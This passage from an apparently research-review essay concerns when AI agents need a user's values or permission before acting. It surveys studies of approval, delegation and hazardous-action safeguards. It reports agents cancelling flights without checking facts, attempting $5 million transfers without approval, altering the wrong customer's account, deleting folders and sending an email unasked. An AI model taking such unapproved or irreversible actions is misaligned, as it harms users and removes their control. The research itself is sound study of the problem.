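Acting more freely is reasonable if the user will find out about any mistake. But of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record to the user in at most half of those runs. In the earlier example of the archive with a backup, deleting first was better than asking only if the principal noticed more than about 73 per cent of wrong deletions in time. A user who hears about the other record only half the time could easily notice fewer. The test did not include the newest models, which may handle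 reversible actions better.

### Missing facts, permission and values

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three reasons for an agent to pause that help sort these errors. The agent may lack a detail that the action requires, be unable to confirm that something is true, or lack permission for a serious step.

Most of the errors in these tests fall into the last two groups. The agents that cancelled the flight had not checked a fact, whether the rebooking was possible. They also needed to know that the user would rather keep the old flight than have none, but almost everyone would. The $500 transfers lacked a required check, and the attempts to send $5 million went beyond what an agent should do without explicit approval. A detailed account of the user's preferences would not have supplied the check or the approval.

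Only the user knows which of the two reservations they mean. As with the two emails about the "Q3 Plan", the agent needs to know what the request refers to, not how the user would make a trade-off, so an agent that knew exactly how much Sophia Silva would pay for an aisle seat could still cancel the wrong flight.

Zhao and colleagues give a plainer example of a factual error. In a simulated shop, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Making the tool check the customer's street address prevented this without reducing the number of completed tasks.

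Missing details can involve values, though. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian imagine a manager who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The agent can identify the right Sarah without knowing the manager's values, but the size of the bonus depends on how the manager weighs her work against the budget. They built a safeguard that checks whether details, evidence or permission are missing before the agent acts. Across 144 test scenarios, it blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and authorised tasks remained usable 75 to 92 per cent of the time. An agent can evidently avoid a lot of harm by recognising what it lacks, even if it learns nothing about its principal's trade-offs.

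A user can also reveal a value by making a factual claim. In another set of tasks from Zhao and colleagues, the user asks the agent to delete a folder that contains one item. If the user adds "It is empty", earlier agents go ahead in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent if the user gives no reason. The claim is false, but it shows why the user doesn't mind losing the folder, so an agent that finds an item in it has good reason to ask.

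### What people want to approve

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks chosen to differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Privacy concern | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted it to ask |
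|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email caused the most concern by a wide margin, even though the assignment had the highest stakes, so stakes alone do not explain why people want control. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students minded because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. They label the assignment task irreversible too, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check its answer before submitting anything.

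All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One admitted telling it to send the message but still expected it to pause, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". People may therefore want to approve an action even when they trust the agent's ability.

The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results (3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. The email task also differed from the others in several ways at once. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences, and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others while holding stakes constant.

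### Which areas of life people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, and each person saw one from each area. The average answer was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where nearly a third of answers were "none".

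These answers don't directly show how breadth affects delegation, because each scenario belongs to a single area. They do include a rough measure of stakes, because people rated how much each task's results would affect their own long-term well-being or identity and the well-being of those they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much they wanted to delegate once the analysis accounted for other factors, such as trust in the AI, though stakes might still matter if they affect trust. People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling.

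That last reason limits what better knowledge of a user's values could achieve. Someone who enjoys planning holidays may want to keep doing it even if an agent could predict all their choices.

In their comments, many people wanted to share the work with the AI. Two-thirds of the usable comments described an AI that helps or works alongside the person, nearly half described one that does the task itself, and some asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Only 8.8 per cent of comments explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. The students' reactions might suggest a much higher share, but the students had just watched an agent send an email in their name, while the survey asked people to imagine a task and describe how the AI should do it.

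Wheeler and colleagues chose scenarios to cover common activities, not to vary particular properties, and the scenarios averaged fewer than 60 answers each. The survey therefore can't show why people would delegate travel more readily than emotional support.

### Preferences that are hard to state

One possible reason is that people can more easily say what they want from a flight than from a conversation about grief. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delegation depends on three factors: how well people can state their preferences beforehand, how easily an agent can verify a good result, and the stakes, including reversibility.

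| Request | Preferences easy to state | Result easy to verify | Stakes | Suitable for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Find a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |

Like designing the logo that Tomašev and colleagues describe, choosing a film depends heavily on taste, even though it is not open-ended in any of the four senses. An agent may be unable to choose well because the viewer won't know what they want to watch until they see some options.

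The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. Something besides them must also affect placement on the scale, because the dress gets the same three ratings as the film but is placed lower. Because the scheme combines stakes with reversibility, we also can't tell how it would treat a large but refundable purchase. Still, it is useful to separate out preferences that are hard to state, because asking more questions beforehand may not help with them, and an agent choosing a film might learn more by showing the person three trailers.

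### An experiment that would separate the four

None of these studies both varies task length, breadth, stakes and reversibility independently and measures how much the agent had to know about its principal's values. The two closest studies do only part of this. Liu and colleagues changed one thing at a time, but measured whether an agent stopped, not what it needed to know. Foster and colleagues varied task length at equal stakes, but their agents were learning by imitation to walk or play a game.

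A suitable experiment could use simulated travellers whose trade-off weights the researchers wrote down in advance. Each agent would arrange either three trips or 36, affecting either two areas of the traveller's life, such as money and sleep, or six. The best and worst results would differ by either €100 or €10,000 in total, regardless of the number of trips. Bookings would be either freely cancellable or final, with the same price either way. Combining these options gives 16 versions of the task. The researchers would supply all the relevant facts and keep the agent's tools and the number of check-ins the same in every version.

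They would then vary what they told the agent about the traveller. The agent would receive half the weights or all of them, as exact figures, narrow ranges or wide ranges, from a source that is either always right or right seven times in ten. With a no-information case, that makes 13 briefings. The knowledge a version requires is the least informative briefing that keeps the traveller's average loss below a set limit. If the broad version needed more weights, breadth would have raised extent. If the €10,000 version needed narrower ranges, stakes would have raised precision, and if it needed the more reliable source, stakes would have raised confidence.

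The limit on losses could be a fixed share of the stakes, such as a tenth, or a fixed sum, such as €10. The experiment should report both, because raising the stakes alone should require a better briefing only if the limit is a fixed sum.

Some agents would fail even with every weight stated exactly, which would suggest that they lacked ability or willingness rather than knowledge. Others would do well with no briefing because they had guessed the traveller's preferences from general knowledge. A program that calculates the best choices from each briefing would show how much information the task requires, regardless of how well a particular AI model uses it. With 50 travellers for each combination, one model would need 10,400 runs, not many more than the 8,942 that Liu and colleagues needed to test 17 models.

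If real travellers took part, the researchers would have to measure each person's weights at least twice, some weeks apart. Otherwise they might mistake a traveller's change of mind for an error by the agent.
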